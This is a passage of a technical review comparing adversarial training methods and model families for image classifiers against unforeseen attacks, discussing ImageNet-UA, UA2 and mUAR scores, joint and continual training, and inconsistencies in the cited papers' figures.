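L∞ training improves both UAR against L∞ and mUAR up to a distortion limit of 4. Raising the limit from 4 to 32 increases UAR against L∞ from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowers mUAR from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would choose the network trained at 16 over the one trained at 4, although its mUAR is almost five points lower.

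Kang and colleagues suggest that strong L∞ training fits the network too closely to L∞ noise. Lower accuracy on unaltered images can't explain the decline, because the network trained on L2 attacks at 4,800 is even less accurate on them and still has an mUAR of 50.5. Robustness also carries over better from L2 to L∞ than from L∞ to L2. The network with the strongest L2 training has a UAR of 80.4 against L∞ attacks, while the one with the strongest L∞ training has only 41.9 against L2 attacks.

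Training with L2 beats training with L∞ only when the training is strong. Training at an L∞ limit of 4 gives an mUAR of 42.3 and 83.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Interpolating between the L2 networks trained at limits of 600 and 1,200 gives almost exactly the same mUAR at that accuracy. A developer willing to give up only about three points of accuracy on unaltered pictures would therefore gain little by switching from L∞ to L2.

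The best mUAR is 50.7, whereas networks trained on one of the attacks reach UARs above 80, and often above 90, against that attack. L2 training did substantially improve results against every attack in mUAR except Fog, even against Elastic, Gabor and Snow, which look nothing like L2 noise. But one of the six attacks, L1, is also bounded by a norm, so mUAR partly measures transfer between norms as well as transfer to other kinds of change.

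### How much of L2's lead comes from JPEG?

In the 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 1.6% for a normally trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With L∞ training, UA2 is 6.4% at 2/255, 7.9% at 4/255 and 10.0% at 8/255. With L2 training at 5 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), it is 13.9%. The increase with L∞ training strength is consistent with the earlier decline, which was clear only above 8/255.

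Nearly all of the L2-trained network's lead comes from the JPEG attack, where it gets 39.7% of pictures right and the L∞-trained network gets 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained network 10.4%. The L∞-trained network does better under four of the seven: Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Snow.

One possible reason is the transform that converts pixels into JPEG's wave patterns. Apart from the colour conversion, it preserves the L2 size of a change but not the L∞ size. L2 training may therefore prepare a network more evenly for changes to the wave patterns than L∞ training. However, L∞-trained networks aren't always weak against JPEG attacks. A ConvNeXt-base and a vision transformer, both trained on L∞ attacks at 4/255, reach 39.0% and 52.6% accuracy under JPEG attack. The ResNet-50's low score may have more to do with that network or its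 higher training limit.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested L2- and L∞-trained networks, apparently on CIFAR-10, against the eight core attacks at medium distortion and four others. The last row of the table averages their results over the core eight. Each cell gives the score, followed by accuracy on unaltered images.

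| Test | L∞ training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, ImageNet-100, best mUAR | 42.3 (83.9%) | 50.7 (76.8%) |
| 2023 version, ImageNet, UA2 | 10.0% (54.5%) | 13.9% (56.1%) |
| 2023 version, ImageNet-100, UA2 | 17.5% (79.7%) | 25.0% (71.6%) |
| 2023 version, CIFAR-10, UA2 | 41.5% (86.1%) | 45.8% (82.3%) |
| 2023 version, CIFAR-10 with generated pictures, UA2 | 51.5% (92.4%) | 51.2% (95.2%) |
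| Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, core eight | 51.4% (85.5%) | 49.6% (91.1%) |

L2 training leads in the first four rows. The last two rows are close, and in them the L2-trained networks do better on unaltered pictures. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a baseline, which seems reasonable because it is never much worse. But the distortion limits used in training aren't matched across norms, so these results don't show that L2 is the better norm in general.

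The averages also don't show how little protection training on either norm gives against an attacker who can choose among attacks. Over all twelve attacks in the test by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, union accuracy was 0.1% after L2 training and 1.3% after L∞ training. The L2-trained network classified 45.1% of images correctly under Elastic and 0.8% under StAdv, although both attacks warp the image. Robustness may therefore not carry over even between two warping attacks, at least at these strengths.

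### Training on two attacks at once

Kang and colleagues found that training jointly on L∞ and L2 raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9, though it takes twice the compute of L2 training. They attacked each training picture in both ways and updated the network on whichever version had the higher loss. Tramèr and Boneh had proposed this "max" strategy in 2019, along with an alternative that averages the losses.

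The choice of strengths may explain the small gain. In every pair, the L2 attack was harder to train against than the L∞ attack. In the strongest pair, ATA is 19.9% for L2 and 40.1% for L∞. The L2 version probably had the higher loss most of the time, so the networks trained mainly on L2. Their results support this:

| Training | Unaltered | UAR against L∞ | UAR against L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
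| L2 at 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2 at 2,400 and L∞ at 8 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

The experiment therefore shows that adding a weaker L∞ attack to L2 training changes very little. It provides less evidence about combinations in which both attacks contribute equally.

Joint training did worse with other pairs of attacks. A network trained only on L1 attacks at distortion size 306,000 had a UAR of 87 against L1 and 59 against L∞. Adding L∞ attacks at size 8 reduced these scores to 62 and 44. The training probably went wrong, because if the two kinds of robustness simply competed, adding L∞ attacks should still have raised the L∞ score.

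Training on L∞ and Elastic together gave erratic results. With limits of 8 for L∞ and 4 for Elastic, the network scored 35 against L∞ and 65 against Elastic. Training on Elastic alone gave 36 and 81. Doubling both limits in the joint training nearly reversed the pattern, with 69 against L∞ and 43 against Elastic, as if a different attack had dominated each run.

### When a trade-off is unavoidable

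Better training can't remove every conflict between robustness to different norms. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for a simple artificial dataset, no classifier can be robust to both L∞ and L1 attacks of certain sizes.

Suppose every picture belongs to class A or class B. One strong feature is +1 in class A and −1 in class B. There are also 10,000 weak features, which average +0.02 in class A and −0.02 in class B, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all of them identifies the class about 98% of the time.

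An L∞ attack of size 0.04 can shift every weak feature to the other class's average while barely changing the strong feature. An L1 attack with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. If it changed the weak features instead, it would shift their sum by only 2, and the class averages of that sum are 400 apart. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack but not the L1 attack, while one that relies on the weak features resists the L1 attack but not the L∞ attack.

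Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. If the strong feature points to A and the weak ones point to B, the picture may be from class A and altered by an L∞ attack, or from class B and altered by an L1 attack. The classifier can't tell these cases apart, so either answer will be wrong in one of them.

Real photographs may not have the structure used in the proof, so experiments are needed to measure how severe the conflict is for them. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared the two strategies from Tramèr and Boneh on CIFAR-10 by training networks on L2, L∞, StAdv and ReColor attacks together. Mean accuracy over the four attacks was almost the same, at 54.2% for the "max" strategy and 54.5% for averaging. But "max" had a union accuracy of 37.4%, compared with 30.4% for averaging, and lost about 3.5 points on unaltered pictures. "Max" is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects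 an attacker to pick the best method.

### Does norm-ball accuracy predict UA2?

Among adversarially trained networks, Kaufmann and colleagues find that those with higher accuracy under L∞ attacks also tend to have a higher UA2. They show this as a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient. Four of these networks appear in their main results:

| Network and training | Accuracy under L∞ at 4/255 | UA2 |
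|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ at 4/255 | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base (a vision transformer), L∞ at 4/255 | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ at 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 at 5 | 34.1% | 13.9% |

The two newer networks beat the two ResNet-50s on both measures. Within each pair, though, the network with the lower L∞ accuracy has the higher UA2. Part of the overall correlation may therefore come from newer networks doing better at everything rather than from L∞ robustness carrying over.

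The relationship does not hold for networks without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0.0% accuracy under the L∞ attack but a UA2 of 19.2%, almost twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-V2-huge and Swin-base also have 0.0% accuracy under L∞, with UA2 scores of 17.7% and 15.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a network can be robust to unforeseen attacks without being robust to norm-bounded ones.

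That conclusion holds only for average robustness, because all three networks score 0.0% under the JPEG attack. They also classify over 85% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 54.5% for the L∞-trained ResNet-50, so attacks can make them misclassify many more pictures before their accuracy drops below that network's.

These comparisons change the attack but not the source of the images. A deployed classifier may face both new attacks and new kinds of image. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance, that OODRobustBench tests adversarially trained models under such changes. They recommend reporting robust accuracy under these changes as well as on familiar data. A network can lose robustness because the attack is new, because the images differ from its training data, or both, and a high UA2 addresses only the first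 cause.

### Random corruptions favour different networks

ImageNet-C, a widely used test of random corruptions, gives almost the opposite ranking. Its score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet. Lower is better, and 100 means as many errors as AlexNet. Kaufmann and colleagues list mCE and UA2 for six ResNet-50s:

| Training | mCE | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
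| Standard | 76.7 | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 4.8% |
| L∞ attacks (8/255) | 85.1 | 10.0% |
| L2 attacks (5) | 89.0 | 13.9% |

The two adversarially trained networks have the highest UA2 and make the most errors on random corruptions. Across all six networks, the correlation between mCE and UA2 is about +0.8, so networks that make more errors on corrupted pictures tend to withstand optimised attacks better. The paper's table caption wrongly states that networks that do well on ImageNet-C also do well against optimised attacks, but the main text correctly links good performance on ImageNet-C to good performance against attacks with random settings.

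Six networks are too few to establish a general rule, and the correlation comes from the two that were adversarially trained. Compared with standard training, AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup all reduce errors on corruptions and slightly raise UA2, so corruption robustness and UA2 can improve together.

Much of the adversarially trained networks' deficit also exists on unaltered pictures. Under the suite's attacks with random settings, the L2-trained network keeps 77% of the accuracy it has on unaltered pictures, and the standard network keeps 73%. Adversarial training seems to reduce ordinary accuracy more than it reduces resistance to random changes. ImageNet-C is still the more relevant test for someone worried about bad weather, because that user needs correct labels and an adversarially trained network gives fewer of them even on unaltered pictures.

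### Three methods beyond training on one norm

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested methods designed to give broader protection.

**Meta Noise Generation (MNG)**, by Madaan and colleagues, trains a second network to add noise to the training images in a way that makes the classifier more robust to L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. MNG samples one type of attack at a time to save compute.

**Perceptual adversarial training (PAT)** limits how far training attacks can move an image in perceptual distance, estimated as in LPIPS. A single limit can cover some warps and colour changes as well as pixel noise.

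**PixMix** blends training pictures with intricate images such as fractals by adding or multiplying their pixel values. It involves no attack, so Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L∞ adversarial training. They used TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered pictures against consistent predictions under attack.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.8% | 7.4% |
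| CIFAR-10 | L2 at 2 | 95.5% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 8/255 | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNG | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PixMix (smaller network) | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 4/255, TRADES | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 8/255, TRADES | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | Standard | 88.7% | 3.2% |
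| ImageNet-100 | L∞ at 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 at 4800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |

The paper's main text overstates the gain from MNG. It gives 21.4% for the best norm-trained baseline and 51.1% for MNG, but the L∞-trained network in the same table scores 39.8%. The gain is therefore 11.3 points, the figure given in the paper's appendix.

The 21.4% baseline is also suspicious. That network was supposedly trained on L2 attacks with a limit of 2, yet it classifies unaltered pictures almost as well as the undefended network. Another table in the paper lists a network trained at half that limit, with 82.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures and a UA2 of 45.8%. Training at a higher limit should lower accuracy on unaltered pictures further, so the 21.4% entry may have the wrong label or come from a failed training run. MNG's UA2 is only 5.3 points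 higher than that of the 45.8% network.

Extra data may account for some of the remaining gain. The MNG network's accuracy on unaltered pictures matches that of the model by Madaan and colleagues in MultiRobustBench, which was trained with extra data. Kaufmann and colleagues report that L∞ training without a noise generator reached a UA2 of 51.5%, as good as MNG's, when it used a set of generated pictures about a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10.

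PAT gains only 1.2 points over the 25.0% baseline in the table, not the 3.6 points implied by the 22.6% in the paper's text. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 3.4 points higher than the L2-trained network's. But halving the L2 limit from 4,800 to 2,400 in the earlier experiments raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by 8.5 points without lowering mUAR, so a better-chosen L2 baseline might remove that advantage too. Adding variation regularization to PAT raises UA2 to 29.5% and lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures to 69.4%.

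PixMix has the cleanest comparison because the networks with and without it share the same architecture and L∞ limit. It adds 7.8 points of UA2 at 4/255 and 6.0 at 8/255, and improves accuracy on unaltered pictures by two to three points. Some of the UA2 gain may come from training on images that resemble the test attacks, since Wood, Gabor and Kaleidoscope, like PixMix, lay patterns over the picture. Scores for the individual attacks would show whether PixMix helps as much against warps and compression noise.

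### Training for attacks as they appear

A developer can also wait until a new attack appears and then train the existing network on it. This is quicker than retraining from scratch, but the network may lose robustness it gained earlier. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied this on CIFAR-10 with a network trained first on L2 attacks and then on StAdv, L∞ and ReColor in turn.

To reduce forgetting, they penalise the network when an attack changes its logits, or raw scores. If $z(x)$ lists the logits for picture $x$ and $S_x$ contains the permitted attacked versions, they minimise

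$$\text{loss under attack}+\lambda\cdot\text{average over } x \text{ of }\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in S_x}\lVert z(\tilde x)-z(x)\rVert_2\Big].$$

The average is over the training pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the logit changes the two attacks can cause, plus a sampling error. But training can directly shrink this sum only for attacks the developer knows. For a new attack, the theorem gives a reason to hope that the penalty helps but doesn't guarantee it.

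The table shows accuracy before and after training on the first new attack alone.

| Stage | Penalty | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L2 | No | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Trained on L2 | Yes | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| Then trained on StAdv | No | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Then trained on StAdv | Yes | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 21.1% |

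Training against StAdv lowers accuracy under L2 attacks by about eight points with the penalty and 24 without it. The penalty helps more before the model has trained against StAdv, raising accuracy under that attack from 2.1% to 48.2%. The StAdv and ReColor tests used only 20 steps, so such a large gain is worth checking with a stronger search. The improvement under L∞ is smaller but was measured with the full AutoAttack.

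The penalty matters much less once the developer knows all four attacks. Training with the penalty, and sampling the attacks the network handles badly more often, gave 58.9% mean accuracy and 34.9% union accuracy after 26.9 hours. Updating the network with the "max" strategy and no penalty took almost the same total time and gave 57.7% mean and 36.0% union accuracy. Training from scratch with "max" took 61.1 hours and gave 54.2% mean and 37.4% union accuracy. Training from scratch did better than updating on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so these CIFAR-10 results may not generalise.

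Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained on 21 attacks, including 17 from ImageNet-UA. They started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ attacks, trained it further on one attack after another, and measured how accuracy changed under the others. Training on norm-ball attacks helped against most of the other kinds, but training on most of those other kinds reduced norm-ball robustness. The starting point may exaggerate this difference, because the network already had norm-ball robustness to lose. Training on each attack also lasted only three passes through the data, and training on Pixel lowered accuracy even under Pixel itself.

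Their method picks one attack at each step. It favours attacks it has seldom tried and those that, when used in training, have recently reduced the network's losses under the same attack and others. After ten passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, average accuracy under the non-norm attacks rose from 35.9% to 50.7%, compared with 49.0% when attacks were chosen at random. In the overall average, where the three norm-ball attacks count for half, the method scored 51.8% and random choice 51.4%, with standard deviations of about 0.4 points over five runs. Most of the benefit therefore comes from including the attacks in training rather than from the way the method chooses among them.

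Wang and colleagues test on the same attacks they train on, so these figures don't measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. Another of their experiments, in which they added the non-norm attacks to training in groups of three, gives some hint of it. Accuracy against two of the groups clearly improved when those groups were added. Accuracy under Snow, Gabor and JPEG hardly changed when other attacks were added. Average accuracy over all the attacks rose steadily, but at least partly because training included more of the tested attacks.

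*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews new loss functions, larger networks, ensembles and training on several attacks, and describes the gains from all of them as limited. It also calls larger networks and ensembles impractical for real deployment because they need so much compute.

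## How do model families compare?

DINOv2 ViT-large has the highest UA2 in the main results of Kaufmann and colleagues, although Meta never trained it on attacks. Two networks trained on L∞ attacks come next. The networks in these results belong to two broad families. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers, such as ViT, Swin and DINOv2, cut the image into patches and learn which patches to combine. But the networks also differ in size, training data and training method, so their ranking doesn't show which family is more robust.

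| Network | Adversarial training | Unaltered | L∞ at 4/255 | UA2 | UA2 as a share of unaltered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 32% |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 29% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 22% |
| Swin-base | None | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 18% |
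| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2% |

The last column adjusts for accuracy on unaltered pictures. By this measure, ViT-base overtakes DINOv2, and the L2-trained ResNet-50 moves from sixth place to fourth. This adjusted share is more useful for studying how much damage the attacks do, but UA2 is still the more relevant measure for choosing a network to deploy, since users need correct labels.

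DINOv2's lead is also uncertain, because the core attacks use the kind of search that failed against it under L∞.

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. A shorter table of highlights gives DINOv2 a UA2 of 27.2% and an L∞ accuracy of 27.7%. DINOv2's eight attack results in the main table average 27.7%, so that is probably the correct UA2, and the shorter table seems to have it in the wrong column. The paper gives ResNet-50 a UA2 of 1.6% in one place and 1.0% in another, and the network's eight results average 1.6%. The text gives ConvNeXt-V2-huge 19.1%, but the main table gives 17.7%. None of these discrepancies changes the order of the networks above, but they are as large as some of the differences between training methods.

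### Comparisons that narrow down the cause

The two versions of ConvNeXt make the cleanest comparison because Kaufmann and colleagues tested them with matched numbers of parameters, the values that a network adjusts during training.

| Parameters | V1, unaltered | V1, UA2 | V2, unaltered | V2, UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 82.1% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 83.8% | 9.7% | 84.9% | 14.9% |
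| 198 million | 84.3% | 10.6% | 85.8% | 19.1% |

V2 scores 4.7 to 8.5 points higher than V1 on UA2, but at most 1.5 points higher on accuracy for unaltered pictures. The smallest V2 network matches a V1 network three times its size. V2 differs from V1 mainly in having a new normalisation layer, which rescales the signals inside the network, and self-supervised pretraining, which uses unlabelled pictures before the network learns the classes. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Different teams published the two versions, so smaller differences in training may also play a part.

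Self-supervised training doesn't always improve robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares seven self-supervised methods with supervised training on ImageNet. Under a mild PGD attack, four of the seven reached 39.6% to 42.4% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for the supervised network. The other three, including the original DINO, reached 25.7% to 26.6%. These differences nearly disappeared under stronger attacks. No network exceeded 1.5% under a harsher PGD setting, or 0.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error.

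Another useful comparison combines a change of network with a change of training. These are the UA2 scores of two convolutional networks, with accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets:

| Network | Normal training | L∞ training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.6% (76.1%) | 7.9% (63.9%) |
| ConvNeXt-base | 9.7% (83.8%) | 22.3% (76.1%) |

Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-base without adversarial training adds 8.1 points. Adversarial training adds 6.3 points to the ResNet-50. Doing both adds 20.7 points, well over the sum of the two separate gains. ConvNeXt-base also loses less accuracy on unaltered pictures. This calculation assumes that the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base is a V1 network and that its training limit was 4/255, as listed in the main table, rather than the 8/255 listed in the highlights table. Comparing it with the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, which gained 8.4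 points, would lead to much the same conclusion.

ConvNeXt-base is newer than ResNet-50 and more than three times as large, and its developers used a more modern training method, so architecture alone does not explain the gap.

Among the adversarially trained networks, ViT-base and ConvNeXt-base are the closest match across families. Their accuracies on unaltered images and under L∞ attacks differ by less than one point, but ViT-base's UA2 is 3.5 points higher. About half of this lead comes from the JPEG attack. ConvNeXt-base does slightly better under Snow and Wood. One network from each family is not enough to conclude that transformers generalise better to unforeseen attacks.

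*RobustART*, an older study, found that vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (networks that combine image patches using simple dense layers) gained more robustness from adversarial training than convolutional networks did, and lost less accuracy on unaltered pictures. But ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network, also gained a lot, so the advantage may not be limited to transformers.

The training method complicates such comparisons further. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) warns that earlier work had not thoroughly studied adversarial training of transformers and could therefore give a biased impression of their robustness. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) identifies one way this can happen. Large-scale adversarial training uses attacks with only a few steps, and these were more effective against a transformer trained with the paper's own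 method than against one trained in the usual way or a conventional convolutional network. Two developers can therefore use the same ε and number of steps but train their networks against attacks of different strength, and the network that faces more effective attacks has more to learn from them.

### Size, data and augmentation on ImageNet

Kaufmann and colleagues report that larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks withstand the core attacks better, but with diminishing returns. Judging by their tables, the gains may stop altogether. ConvNeXt-V2-huge is slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures (86.3%) than the next size down, which has 198 million parameters, but its UA2 is lower (17.7%). V1 levels off even earlier, gaining only 0.9 points between 89 and 198 million parameters.

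Training on more labelled data seems to have raised ConvNeXt-V2-large's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.5 points but barely improved its accuracy under attack. The version in the main results, which also trained on ImageNet-22K, a larger collection of about 14 million pictures, has a UA2 of 19.2%. The 198-million-parameter network in the V1 and V2 comparison, which is the same size and presumably trained on standard ImageNet alone, has a UA2 of 19.1%.

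For transformers, the amount of data may matter more. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that the size of the pretraining dataset fundamentally affects robustness, especially for vision transformers. Even ImageNet-21k, the 14-million-picture collection, was too small for them to show better scaling.

In the earlier version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues tested eight networks that had not been adversarially trained. The networks were trained on all ImageNet classes, but the test limited their predictions to 100 classes.

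| Network | Unaltered | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, a very small network | 84.1% | 12.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.6% | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50 with Stylized ImageNet | 94.6% | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50 with Patch Gaussian | 93.6% | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 95.1% | 23.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.9% | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, about a billion training pictures | 97.1% | 19.0 |

Model size and accuracy on unaltered images hardly affect mUAR here. SqueezeNet makes nearly four times as many errors on these images as the standard ResNeXt-101, but their mUARs differ by only 0.6.

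Training on about a billion pictures, roughly a thousand times the usual number, raised the ResNeXt's mUAR by 5.6 (5.4 in the paper's text). Fog and Snow account for 60% of this gain, while UAR against JPEG rose only from 1.8 to 1.9. This may be partly because large collections contain many photographs taken in bad weather, though Kang and colleagues did not test this. They note that extra data helps much more on many other robustness benchmarks.

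AugMix, which mixes simple random changes to each training picture, raised mUAR by 10 points without any extra pictures. It improved results against every attack in the score except JPEG. In the 2023 version, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's UA2 by less than two points. The two results are closer in relative terms, since AugMix more than doubled UA2 and raised mUAR by about three quarters. The earlier score, mUAR, also includes very mild attacks and only 100 possible answers, so a moderately robust network can earn more points on it.

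Other augmentations did better than AugMix in the 2023 version. CutMix pastes a piece of one training picture into another, and MoEx swaps statistics between the internal representations of two pictures. Each gave a ResNet-50 a UA2 of about 6%. L∞ training at 2/255 gave a similar 6.4%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 69.1%, compared with 78.6% for CutMix. CutMix cannot replace adversarial training against pixel noise, however, since the CutMix network classified only 0.5% of pictures correctly under the L∞ attack.

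DeepAugment and AugMix combined scored 1.8%, which is lower than the score for either alone in another of the paper's tables. But the standard ResNet-50 scored 1.0% in the table with the combination and 1.6% in the other, so the two tables may come from slightly different tests.

### Newer encoders and vision-language models

The main results of the 2023 paper include no vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 networks, including several vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. They altered the pictures in six ways, using random perturbations, two types of geometric mask, added objects, common corruptions, and artistic versions of the same subjects. None of the attacks used the network's gradients.

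They measure the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. Lower is better. If $x$ is the number of training pictures, their fitted line is

$$\text{attack success rate}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}x .$$

The fitted attack success rate falls by about 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training pictures. Across the study's whole range, from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, it falls only from about 36% to 23%. A separate fit gives a drop of 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in network size. Larger networks also tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so part of the drop attributed to each factor may come from the other.

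Individual networks can be far from the line. Attacks on DINOv2-G, the largest of its family, had the lowest success rate of all, 10.3%, while the formula predicts about 30% from the size of its dataset alone. SigLIP was almost as robust, but it trained on about 155 times as many pictures. Most CLIP networks were less robust than the formula predicts, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to lower-quality pictures and captions from the web. This is plausible, since Meta selected DINOv2's training pictures carefully, but the networks also differ in size and training method.

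DINOv2 therefore leads in two different tests. Misleading gradients can't explain its lead here, because these attacks don't use gradients. It seems unusually good at recognising masked, corrupted or restyled pictures. But this ability is closer to resisting ImageNet-UA's attacks with random settings than with optimised ones, so the result doesn't show how much of DINOv2's UA2 would remain under a stronger search for attack settings.

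*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows that optimised attacks work on DINOv2. The attacks target a network's internal features instead of its final answer, so one altered picture can disrupt several tasks. The changes are small, about 2.5 levels out of 255 for a typical pixel value. In a test of finding matching photographs, the attacks severely reduced the performance of every version of DINOv2. The giant version was more robust than the large version, although it was no better at the task on unaltered pictures. Attacks on the visual part of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, also disrupted its captions and its answers to questions about pictures.

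### Smaller networks often win on CIFAR-10

MultiRobustBench reports nearly the opposite result for network size. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, three times each. They repeated the experiment with perceptual, L∞ and L2 training attacks, and with a mixture of L1, L2 and L∞. The two smaller networks generally had higher competitiveness ratios, which measure accuracy relative to a reference network trained on the same attack.

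Accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't explain why the smaller networks did better under attack. After perceptual training, they were also more accurate on unaltered pictures, but after L∞ training, ResNet-101 was much more accurate on those pictures and still scored lower under attack. The effect also varied by attack. After perceptual training, larger networks tended to have better worst-case ratios under StAdv, which moves pixels, and ReColor, which changes colours. Smaller ones did better under the other seven attacks.

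Extra training data raised the average ratio. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with 70% of each batch drawn from a million generated images. After perceptual training, the average ratio reached 69.14, which they call the best result so far, ahead of the leaderboard's 67.76. But they tested with ordinary PGD and a weaker version of APGD, while the leaderboard uses targeted APGD and FAB. They acknowledge that the scores aren't directly comparable, so their claim to the best result isn't supported. Their comparison of networks trained with and without extra data is sound, because both faced the same attacks.

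Extra generated pictures had a less predictable effect on the worst-case ratio. They left it roughly unchanged after perceptual or L∞ training, lowered it after L2 training and raised it after training on all three norms. For the perceptually trained network, they improved the worst-case ratio under the norm-ball, JPEG and perceptual attacks, but it did not improve under Elastic and fell significantly under StAdv and ReColor. The generated pictures apparently improved robustness to the kinds of change already used in training more than robustness to moved pixels or altered colours.

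Longer training also widened the gap between the average and worst-case ratios, with the average generally rising and the worst case falling over 200 passes through the data. With perceptual training, the worst-case ratio fell because of the Elastic attack, but adding an Elastic attack to the training hardly changed the curves. After about 100 passes, the network also began to lose robustness to the perceptual attack it was training on, a sign of overfitting. A developer who tracked only the average ratio would miss both problems and keep training.

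### Why the benchmarks disagree about size

The benchmarks compared different kinds of network after different kinds of training. The ConvNeXt-V2 networks had no adversarial training, so they couldn't become too specialised in resisting the attack used in training, as Dai and colleagues suspect their larger ResNets did. The earlier ImageNet-UA results make their suspicion plausible, since strong L∞ training kept improving robustness to L∞ attacks after mUAR had begun to fall.

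The amount of data may matter as much. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million, and a large network can memorise a small dataset more easily. Dai and colleagues trained only ResNet-18 on the extra pictures, not the larger ResNet-101, so their experiment can't show whether more data would remove the small networks' advantage.

The two families also barely overlap in size. The ResNets have roughly 11 to 43 million parameters, and the ConvNeXts in the matched comparison have 28 to 198 million. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 are almost the same size and differ mainly in the design of their building blocks, so a drop between them is better evidence about the effect of design than about the effect of size.

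Finally, the attacks and scores differ. UA2 uses one medium strength for each attack, while the average ratio covers twenty strengths, many of them beyond the limits used in training. The average ratio also divides every network's accuracy on an attack by that of the reference network, ResNet-18. An attack on which ResNet-18 reaches 20% accuracy therefore counts four times as much per point as one on which it reaches 80%. This doesn't favour small networks directly, but larger networks score lower if they happen to be weak against the heavily weighted attacks.

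Size alone is a poor basis for choosing a network. Larger ConvNeXts usually had a higher UA2 when trained without adversarial training, but smaller ResNets often did better after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Size made almost no difference for undefended ResNets on the earlier ImageNet-UA.

### What a fair comparison needs

To separate causes, researchers would have to change one factor at a time. For ConvNeXt, this means training four networks of the same size, one with both self-supervised pretraining and the new layer, one with only the pretraining, one with only the new layer, and one with neither. They should train each version several times, because the small spread in UA2 between repeated attacks on one trained network doesn't measure how much the score would vary between training runs.

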